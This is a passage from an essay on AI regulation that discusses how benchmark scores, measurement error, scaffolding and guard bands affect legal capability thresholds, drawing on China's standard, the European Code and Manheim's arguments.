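It would therefore apply the duties from 45.1% upwards, and the model with 46% would have to meet them.

The standard error doesn't include the effect of the scaffold, which moved one model's score on a software benchmark by up to 11 points. If the developer used a weak scaffold and a better one would add 11 points, the model would score 57%. To cover this possibility as well, the authority would have to lower its limit to 50 − 11 − 4.9, or about 34%. That limit would also catch a model that scores only 35%, far below the 50% threshold, with the best scaffold available.

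A better solution is to require a test with a strong scaffold before applying the guard band. If the score rises to 57%, the model clearly exceeds the threshold. If it stays at 46%, the developer can add tasks. With four times as many tasks, the standard error falls to 1.5 points and the limit rises to 47.5%, so a model that again scores 46% does not face the extra duties. The guard band therefore gives developers a reason to test more precisely.

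Whether the guard band goes above or below the threshold depends on who should bear the risk of an error. If crossing the threshold leads to more testing, the band should go below it, because an unnecessary test does less harm than a missed danger. If it leads to a heavy fine, the authority might put the band above the threshold, as the police do with speed limits, and act only at 54.9% or higher. A pass mark can also have a guard band. China's standard compares the measured rate directly with 90%, but an authority that wanted a model with a true rate of 90% to have only a 5% chance of passing would require about 91.6% on 1,000 questions.

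Europe's Code takes a similar approach but gives no formula. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for uncertainties such as weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The Code leaves the size of the margin to each developer, so one might choose 2 points and another 15 for the same test.

### Whether scores are fit for law

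Critics of score-based rules have a strong case. Suppose an authority measures 52% on the hacking test and imposes the extra duties. The developer then hires a second team, which uses another scaffold and gets 45%. Both teams worked honestly, and a judge cannot decide which score counts unless the law prescribes a procedure, which may be out of date within a year or two. The developer also benefits from a low score and controls much of the work that could raise it.

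Manheim accepts that scores are unstable but warns against both trusting evaluations and ignoring them. Without evaluations, policymakers fall back on impressions or leave the industry to regulate itself. He argues that the first data point is the most valuable, so even a poor evaluation helps if its readers understand what the testers measured. He also argues that information has value only if it can change what someone does, so evaluations need clear legal rules on how companies must respond to the results.

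Manheim writes about policy in general and doesn't defend any particular legal threshold. His argument shows that authorities should look at scores, but they could do so without a law that attaches automatic consequences to a score of 50%. An authority could read the full report, ask questions and use its judgement, as the European Code allows. But it may then treat two developers with equally dangerous models differently, and neither developer can predict how it will be treated.

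Lawmakers can also choose a trigger that is easier to measure, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. According to Huxiu, California's SB 53 also counts computation used for later retraining. Two auditors with the same records should get nearly the same total. But computation is a poor measure of danger, because a small model trained for hacking may be more dangerous than a large one trained to translate. Lawmakers therefore face the same trade-off as testers, whose most reproducible evaluations are often the least valid.

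How stable a score must be for legal use depends on what happens when it is wrong. Manheim's argument is most convincing for triggers, where a false alarm usually leads to an extra test. It is less convincing for bans, since a developer could lose a product because of the scaffold used in a test. A law could reduce that risk by requiring a second test by an independent team when a score falls within the guard band, and by reserving bans for cases in which other evidence also indicates a danger.
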